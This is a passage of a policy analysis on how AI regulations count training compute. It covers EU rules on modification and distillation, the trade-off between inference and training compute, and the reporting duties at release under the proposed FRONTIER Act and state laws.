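The substitutes are usually much stricter. The modifier of a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train may add up to about 1.7 × 10^26 if it knows the original figure, but only a fiftieth as much if it doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure. In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects original providers to review what their licences say about modifications.

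A modifier that becomes a provider has duties that depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission asks the modifier to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The Commission used a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But under a relative limit, a company modifying a very large model could use the 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the example without being presumed to be a provider. That is about seventeen times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and would cost about $170 million at Clark's prices.

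The rule has a different weakness when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose three unrelated companies modify the 100-billion-parameter model one after another, each using 30% as much compute as had already gone into it.

| Company | Adds (FLOP) | Total afterwards (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| First modifier | 1.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Second modifier | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
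| Third modifier | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.32 × 10^25 |

The total more than doubles (1.3^3 ≈ 2.2), and the second modifier takes it past 10^25. The law then presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. But each company has added less than a third, so none of the three becomes a provider under the indicative test, and the original developer isn't responsible for changes that unrelated companies make to its model. If the original developer had done all the work itself, it would have had to notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

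An earlier draft of the guidelines would have closed this gap. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), published in April, measured modifications against fixed numbers. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, the draft also presumed that a modifier became the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The second modifier in the chain would have met that condition, but the final guidelines don't contain it.

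The Commission could still act against such a chain, since one third is only an indication and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. It might also say that "original model" means the first one in the chain. On that reading, the second modifier would become a provider, because its 2.3 × 10^24 is 39% of the first model's compute. However, if each company added 30% of the first model's compute, the total would still reach 1.14 × 10^25 with no company above a third.

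The chain is hypothetical, and the Commission says that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. Companies also can't avoid the rule by hiring one another, because work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. A single company doing extensive post-training on another company's base model is more realistic. If it uses more compute than the original pretraining did, as Cursor did for Composer 1.5, and the base had little other training, it far exceeds the one-third threshold and the rule works as intended.

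### Counting rules for fine-tuning and expansion

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for ways a model could formally stay below a threshold while becoming as capable as models above it. They wrote before the Commission's final guidelines and were considering the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted.

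Under an unclear rule like that one, a developer could train a model to just below the threshold, continue training it on general data, and call the rest "fine-tuning". Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting all fine-tuning to prevent this would go too far, because most fine-tuning takes under 1% of the original training compute and regulators can't track it all. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

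They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one step or in several added together. The figure comes from data on language models trained at different sizes, in which the loss varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute. An improvement of about 2% is therefore needed to be reasonably sure that it is real. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2% improvement requires compute to grow by a factor of

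0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up. The 15% answers a different question from the EU's one third. It decides whether compute enters the total, whereas the EU's fraction decides who is responsible for the model. In the three-company chain, every modification would count under the 15% rule, but somebody would still have to be made responsible for the result.

The derivation shows when an improvement in loss becomes detectable, which is not the same as when a model becomes more dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute, which a 15% cutoff would ignore. The cutoff also creates an abrupt jump in the total, because a developer that stops at 14% counts nothing. The EU's approach of counting everything the provider does seems better for large developers,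 who have to track their compute anyway. The 15% rule makes more sense for the thousands of small modifiers, though few of them could get near a frontier threshold.

The other technique, model expansion, uses a small trained model's parameters as part of a larger network, which then learns faster than one trained from scratch. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this reduced training compute by 20% to 76%. A law that counts only the compute used after the expansion could miss the compute used to train the small model. The EU includes it by counting the compute used to train reused weights.

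Even when all the parts are added up, efficiency gains can keep a model below a threshold. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch takes 8 × 10^24 in total, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or lower it to about a fifth of its normal level to cover the largest savings.

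But better algorithms also save compute, and no regime lowers its threshold for each developer that adopts one. To do that, regulators would have to decide which savings are loopholes and which are progress, and keep an up-to-date list of reductions. Lowering the threshold for everyone, or reviewing capable models below it, would be simpler. The FRONTIER Act would make it difficult to lower the threshold, whether for individual developers or for everyone, because it lets officials raise its compute threshold by regulation but not reduce it.

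### Distillation

Distillation is harder to count, because the student model can benefit from the teacher's training without reusing any of its weights. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP. The developer uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a 50-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including the trillion from the teacher. Under the EU annex, the developer counts the generation of the data but not the teacher's training, so the student's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Counting the teacher's training too would raise the total to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

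Casper and colleagues regard leaving out the compute used to train teacher models as the most important loophole to close. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from R1, a stronger model of its own. V3's widely quoted budget of about $6 million left out R1's training. They read the Commission's draft as supporting counting teacher models' training compute, but the final annex expressly excludes it.

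Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related techniques. In kickstarting, a student model learns a task from a trained model's demonstrations and may eventually surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier reinforcement-learning agents to train a new one. They conclude that such techniques can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten, but the evidence varies widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5. In another case, a small model distilled from Meta's Llama 2 needed fifty times less.

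They propose that a regulator either cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher, or lower the threshold tenfold for models made in these ways. Either remedy would cover the student in the example. Covering every student of a large teacher would also bring in models small enough to run on a phone. The lower threshold avoids that, but a factor of ten is near the top of the savings they found for most methods, so it would treat many students as more capable than they are. Both remedies also depend on the regulator knowing that the teacher exists, which is doubtful if the developer has kept it secret.

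A developer that distills a rival's model doesn't know how much compute went into that model. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their joint advisory, the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

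China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the American statements an attack on the country's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman called them unfounded, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's first release, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

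Even if the accusations are all correct, counting the distilled data would barely change the students' training totals. CNN also reports that Anthropic alleges three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens and the model had 500 billion active parameters (both figures are invented), generating the text would have taken 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. The data's value comes from the teacher's training, which the EU annex excludes. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention the teacher's training, and a student with its own weights is hardly a modification of the teacher.

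Casper and colleagues propose that developers estimate the compute behind the queries they purchase. They also propose a separate threshold for money spent, since a developer knows what it paid. A spending threshold would help with expensive purchases, but distilled data is useful largely because it is cheap compared with the training it replaces, so a company could stay below that threshold too. The EU's power to designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP looks more promising than any change to the count for dealing with a capable student model that has a small training total.

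### Runs spread over many sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several data centres. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that this could undermine compute thresholds. He was referring to proposals that would make data centres check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a large model. A customer could stay below the limit at each facility by spreading its run over enough of them, and the government would find it harder to see the run's full scale.

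Transformer replied that a secret frontier run is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie brazenly to the government, with a good chance of getting caught.

The two arguments are partly about different rules. If the duty falls on the developer, splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the total. When five sites each perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the same model, the developer must report the sum, 1.2 × 10^26. The EU's hardware method works this way: the provider multiplies the number of chips by the hours used, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, and adds up the results. Ball's objection applies to rules that count compute separately at each facility, and to regulators that rely on data centres to check developers' reports. Developers can spread compute across facilities without any bad intent, as Anthropic's long list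 of suppliers shows.

Ball didn't know whether a training run could extend across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. The sites also have to keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, so the distance between them limits the speed of training. But he pointed out that almost everyone in AI research would gain from solving these problems, since large companies want to pool their sites and universities want to pool their few chips.

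If a run has many owners, the total is still a simple sum, but it is less obvious who must report it. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which leaves out groups that cooperate without an agreement. When a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the European Commission will decide case by case who the provider is. It says this is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

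## Replacing training compute with inference compute

Even a complete count of training compute can't show how well a model will perform, because the same weights give better answers when run with more compute. A developer can use this to make up for a smaller training run, to an extent that depends on the task, but whether they can afford to do so depends on how many answers they need.

### How a fixed model gives better answers

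The simplest method is to have the model write more before it answers, since working step by step lets it correct mistakes along the way. The gains were modest until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that they could be much larger if a model was first trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares o1 with GPT-4o, which was probably its base model. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A developer with a 10^24 FLOP model could add training on that scale and stay far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

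Longer reasoning has diminishing returns. Accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the compute used. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives this pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning. If a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, the next 15 points require another tenfold increase.

Another method is repeated sampling, in which the user runs the model many times on the same question and keeps the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

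1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a programming problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. If the model has no chance of solving the problem on a single attempt, more attempts don't help. The user also has to identify the attempt that worked, which is easy when software can test a program or check a formal proof. For an essay or a medical diagnosis, the user has to rely on another model's judgement or on a vote among the attempts, and extra attempts stop helping sooner. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that extra sampling beats extra training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, and that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

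Search combines the two methods by exploring several continuations, scoring them, and extending the promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. When it played directly from its network, without search, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When it searched through possible moves first, its rating was 5,185. With a gap that large, the version without search would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

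### Two routes past a training threshold

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in his February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that these methods threaten training thresholds in two ways.

In one, the extra inference comes after release. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like a model trained with 10^27. The model would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold but would perform like one at ten times the American threshold. Ord's rule of thumb is

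Effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

In the example, 24 + 0.7 × 4 gives 26.8, or roughly 27. The 0.7 is a rough middle value, because the research he relied on suggested that ten times the inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pretraining, which is 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude.

Ord didn't expect anyone to run a mass-market product this way. He thought the threat would begin with someone who multiplied inference compute by a huge factor, such as 100,000, for a small number of important tasks. He also accepted that the known techniques reach plateaus, where further compute adds nothing, but he saw developers quickly raising the amount of compute at which this happens. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

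In his February essay, Ord wrote that inference scaling could break the strategy of governing AI through training thresholds. By October, he had softened this to "complicate". He pointed out that large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. The measurements published since then fit the October version better.

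In the other route, the developer uses the results of inference for training. It has a model reason at length about many problems, keeps the best results, and trains a new model of the same size to produce them directly. The developer then repeats the cycle with the new model, which reasons from a higher starting point. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself using search, then adjusted its network to predict the moves the search had favoured. Ord calculates that it completed about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours it had overtaken the program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol.

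If this route worked, it would matter more to a regulator because the gains end up in the weights. The finished model needs no extra inference, so the developer can serve it cheaply to millions of people, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights gets its full ability. Success in Go may not carry over to language models, because most uses of language have no equivalent of a clear winner. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen to make the full cycle work for language models.

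Generating data at this scale also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a 91-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains on the best trillion. Generation takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training about 5.5 × 10^23, so a rule that counted only parameter updates would miss three-quarters of the total. The EU's count for the 10^25 threshold would include generation, as long as the data stayed private. The second route is therefore a much less effective way than the first to avoid a rule that counts generated data.

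### Measuring the exchange rate

The standard estimates come from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They fitted curves to published results for several techniques and trained their own agents to play Hex, a board game, at different sizes and with different amounts of search. They then estimated how much extra compute per answer a smaller model would need to match a larger one.

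| Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and failures that cost little | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on particular facts, since more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. For the last row, Villalobos and Atkinson had evidence only from programming problems and formal mathematics. The exchange rate between training and inference compute also varied with the agent's skill. In Hex, weak agents needed about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search to save one order of magnitude of training. For strong agents, 1.1 orders of magnitude more search could replace 1.6 of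 training, and near perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Combining techniques usually saved less than the sum of their separate savings, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude in total.

Those figures predate reasoning models. MIRI's proposal for a treaty with training caps prompted Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the institute, to revisit the question in August 2026. He matched public benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. He then grouped the runs by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

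On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These totals cover all 198 questions in the benchmark. If the testers asked each question once, the 10^25 FLOP models used about 560 tokens per question and the 10^24 FLOP models about 8,100.

Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute saved. But the ratio of his token figures is 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 would be a factor of 25. Both numbers fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100, and he considers his result consistent with theirs.

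But the 2023 estimates are in computation, while he counted tokens, and each token takes less computation on a smaller model. If each model is the best size for its training compute, the 10^24 model has about a third as many parameters as the 10^25 model. It then uses 14 to 25 times the tokens but only 4 to 8 times the computation. Under that assumption, a developer could cut training compute tenfold with a less than tenfold increase in inference compute, which is a smaller increase than the 2023 estimates suggested.

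The rate is less precise than either figure makes it look. Each of his training-compute groups spans half an order of magnitude, so two models from groups one order apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the token gap is 1.2 orders, the true rate could be between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of tokens per order of training compute.

### Plateaus and task differences

Ruiloba Portilla also looked for signs that developers could scale inference without limit and found none. When he split the models by half-year of release, the scores levelled off in every period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so nobody reached the top scores with inference alone. Newer models did better with the same number of tokens, and on some benchmarks, such as the AIME mathematics competition, they kept improving up to larger token counts before levelling off.

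His cleanest comparison uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer conversations and tool use, the smaller model gained more.

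The larger model generally gained more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks. This qualifies Ord's expectation that inference helps most with problems that take people a long time. Long reasoning does help with such problems, but a model may need a lot of training before it can keep a long chain of reasoning on track. The evidence for this is thin, since each slope in the comparison is based on two reasoning settings, low and high.

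The pair also shows that a model's design affects how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute. The smaller model has 3.6 billion active parameters and the larger has 5.1 billion, so the smaller one uses about 70% as much compute per token, despite the ninefold difference in training compute. A developer replacing the larger model with the smaller would get little of the saving per token that the earlier calculation assumed.

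### What benchmark data can't show

Except for the gpt-oss pair, this kind of analysis compares models from different companies and years. A 10^24 model that uses 1.6 million tokens may well be a recent reasoning model, and a 10^25 model that uses 111,300 may be an older one that answers directly. In that case, some of the apparent gains from extra tokens came from reasoning training, better data or distillation. The plateaus have the same problem, because the runs with the most tokens may come from wordy models rather than from models that have stopped benefiting from more thinking. Measuring the exchange rate properly would require training models of several sizes by the same method and running each one at many token budgets.

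Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that most of the training figures for closed models are estimates and that the benchmarks lean towards science and problems with checkable answers. His data also leave out repeated sampling, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest trade-off between training and inference compute. Even if performance plateaus in a single run, a user who samples repeatedly and has a good program for checking the answers might not reach a plateau at the same point. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

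Newer evidence is piecemeal. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects cases in which extra inference compute closed the gap between models. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting by generating many solutions and repeatedly combining them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These cases show what is possible on chosen benchmarks, but not the average rate at which inference compute can replace training compute.

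For open-ended work, *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems plan and interpret machine-learning experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 made better use of experimental compute as it spent more tokens on reasoning. An elaborate setup that cost 53% more than the model's maximum reasoning setting was 1.38 times as efficient, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

### When the shift is affordable

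A developer that trains a smaller model saves compute once and then pays extra for every answer. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the break-even point: a model that is cheaper to train and dearer to run is the better choice only below a certain volume of output. That volume is

Training compute saved ÷ extra compute per answer

A model sized to get the most from 10^25 FLOP of training has about 290 billion parameters, and one sized for 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion. If the larger model writes 1,000-token answers, the smaller one would need 14 to 25 times as many tokens to match their quality.

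| | Larger model | Smaller model, 14 times the tokens | Smaller model, 25 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 14,000 | 25,000 |
| FLOP per answer | 5.8 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4.6 × 10^15 |
| Extra FLOP per answer | – | 2.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^15 |
| Answers before the saving is used up | – | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion |

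A few billion answers is not many for a popular service. If the larger model generates 100 billion tokens a day, it produces 100 million such answers daily. At that volume, the smaller model's extra inference would cancel out the training saving of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 23 to 46 days. Over a full year, the extra inference would take between 7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 8 to 16 times the training saving.

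The developer would also need more chips to serve the same customers. Ord points out that if a model relies on 100 times as much inference, the same hardware can run only 1% as many copies. Companies with mass-market products therefore have good commercial reasons to avoid this route, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected them to do the opposite, using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this expectation, showing that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would minimise training compute.

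The result is different for somebody who needs only a few answers. At Clark's price of $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP. Ten thousand answers from the smaller model would cost an extra $20 to $40, against $9 million saved on training. Even at Ord's factor of 100,000, a single answer would take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $18, if the model could make use of that much computation. (Inference uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real prices would be several times higher, which changes nothing here.)

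So the shift suits criminals as well as companies that want to accelerate their own research or serve a few wealthy customers. Among dangerous uses, hacking seems to fit best, because an attacker can test thousands of attempted exploits on a private copy of the target and keep the one that works. Hacking is therefore close to the last row of Villalobos and Atkinson's table. Making a pathogen fits less well, since testing each attempt takes a laboratory and weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues add that an attacker may not need a closed frontier model if extra inference can bring a freely downloadable one up to the same level.

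Falling prices will extend these uses. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, fell about 73-fold a year, the median of widely scattered trends. A weighted average of the same trends gave 32,000-fold, which dropped to 27-fold when he removed a score level that the very expensive o1 had distorted. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The cost fell about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

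The lower estimate seems safer for planning. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, which would exaggerate any decline measured by benchmark scores. Cheaper chips don't move the break-even point in the example, because they cut the price of training and inference alike. It moves only if the small model reaches the same quality in fewer tokens, or if each token takes less computation. But someone with a fixed budget and no plans to train a model benefits from every price cut. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

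### Thresholds that combine training and inference

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the model's total. They start from the inference compute of a model trained in the standard way, which they put at about 10^11 FLOP per request for a 10^24 model. If the developer uses 10^15 FLOP instead, they value the excess at about two orders of training compute, so the model counts as 10^26 and crosses the EU's threshold. (They describe the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

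The baseline is a more serious problem than the slip. A model of that size uses roughly 10^11 FLOP per token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, three orders of magnitude above the baseline. Taken literally, the rule would treat every 10^24 FLOP model that writes a page of text as a 10^26 FLOP model, and it would cover hundreds of models that make no unusual use of inference. A workable version would need a baseline in tokens per answer, and regulators would have to decide how many tokens are normal for a chat, a legal brief and a week of programming.

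Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest that developers may seldom use heavy inference to avoid a threshold, because it makes every interaction more expensive. They add that in mathematics and coding, where heavy inference is most effective, a regulator would have to monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP.

Ord's formula, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, could itself serve as a threshold. With a weight of 0.7, a 10^24 model would reach an effective 10^25 at 27 times normal inference. But the evidence allows any weight from 0.5 to 1, so the required multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100. The formula also puts no limit on the gains from inference. It would rate a 10^22 model running at 20,000 times normal inference as equal to a 10^25 model, although such a weak model would probably have stopped improving long before that point.

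Ord rejects a joint threshold for a different reason. He argues that a training threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, whereas a joint threshold would depend on how somebody uses the model. A customer could push the same weights over the threshold by changing a setting, and if the weights were available for download, the developer wouldn't know. Nobody knows before release how customers will run a model, so a joint threshold could at best govern duties that apply during use.

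He suggests two training thresholds. One would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, would cover models with post-training that prepares them for heavy inference. He concedes that this blurs the line. The distinction is also less useful now that reasoning training is routine, because the lower threshold would in practice apply to nearly every serious model above 10^24. A legislature could get almost the same result by setting one threshold at 10^24. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 40 organisations had developed a model above 10^24 by the end of 2024, and fewer than 20 had developed one above 10^25. Both numbers will have grown since.

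Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that a threshold aimed at developers shouldn't include inference compute, because the companies and people who use a model decide how much of it to use. They would count inference only when a developer builds it into training. This is sensible for models with published weights, but less convincing for a developer that runs its own reasoning model, because that developer sets the default and maximum amounts of inference compute.

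### The inference gap

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning starts from that kind of control. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, identifies three gaps in rules that focus on training:

- Threshold decoupling: a developer can pair a model below the threshold with heavy inference and match frontier performance without the stricter duties.
- Evaluation staleness: tests at one inference budget say little about the same model at a higher one.
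- Reasoning opacity: some companies hide a model's reasoning from auditors, and visible reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what produced the answer.

His example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 shows that a strong model can fall below the EU's threshold. It is weaker evidence that inference compute explains the performance, because R1 also had extensive reinforcement learning and o1 also used long reasoning.

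Caparelli Piochi would keep the existing thresholds and proposes a duty for each gap. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget and at lower ones. For high-risk applications, they would also log the full reasoning and let auditors see it on request. He would add these duties to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which, as Ord notes, already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

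The testing duty is the most useful of the three because it measures what the model can do when pushed, without requiring agreement on an exchange rate first. Its weakness is that it sets the budget per call. An AI agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, as Caparelli Piochi himself stresses, and a user can sample the same question a thousand times. At a ceiling of 25,000 tokens per call, 300 calls can use 7.5 million tokens. Testers would need to set a budget for the whole task, based on what a plausible attacker could afford. Goemans and colleagues recommend much the same, and say developers are increasingly asking what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time.

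A log is of limited use to an auditor if the written reasoning doesn't match the computation behind the answer, and ensuring that match is an unsolved problem. Caparelli Piochi accepts this and two other limits. A company that publishes its weights can describe suitable budgets but can't enforce them, and none of the duties would catch a distilled model that performs well without heavy inference.

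All of these tests also need an existing model and a rule that selects it for testing. Ord suggests that regulators could select models by measured capability, assuming a large inference budget. The AI Act's power of designation allows this, but California's SB 53 does not. For a reporting threshold, the tenfold buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested is a simpler precaution, though it means testing more harmless models.

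A cap leaves less room for error. If Villalobos and Atkinson's rates hold, a training cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow performance equal to that of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP on most language tasks, and with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP on some tasks whose answers are easy to check. Lowering the cap by three or four orders of magnitude to cover those tasks would prohibit a great many harmless models. A government worried about those tasks would have to limit how people run models as well as how they train them.

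## Duties that fall due at release

Most current rules for frontier models use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but require the paperwork at release. If a company starts a training run in March, finishes it in June and releases the model to customers in October, a typical American rule covers the company from March but requires no report on the model until October.

### The FRONTIER Act

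The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, is the most detailed federal example. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The House of Representatives text defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A company can therefore send an unfinished model to an outside laboratory for testing without having to report it, but giving even one ordinary customer access makes the report due. The definition also covers foreign commerce, so an American developer apparently couldn't avoid the duty by launching abroad first.

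Part of the report is basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. The rest covers the assessments of catastrophic risk the developer made under its safety framework, what they found and how far outsiders took part. But the bill requires only larger developers to have such a framework. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million at Clark's prices, so a company could cross the compute threshold well before it counted as large, and its report might then contain nothing about risk.

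The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the report. It must justify each redaction publicly and send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It may also defer publication if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, but the Under Secretary must have the report by the time that deployment starts. The deferral has no time limit, so a few defence contractors could use a model for years before the public saw a report on it.

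The report doesn't have to show that the model is safe. A developer whose tests found a serious danger could meet this duty by saying so on its website on launch day. Larger developers would also have to follow their own published procedure for deciding whether to release. A separate part of the bill provides for emergency orders.

None of this is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they split up because it would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had wanted a committee to take the bill up in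 September and add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

After the Democrats won both houses in November's elections, the partnership behind the bill weakened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. She published a summary of a new version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers. The July version is still a useful example because its release provisions closely follow state law.

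### Release in state, European and Chinese law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" almost as the federal bill does and sets the same deadline for the report. It explicitly requires every frontier developer to publish the product information, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million to add their risk assessments, a distinction the federal bill only implies. It allows redactions but has no deferral for confidential deployments.

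The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California in requiring disclosure at release.

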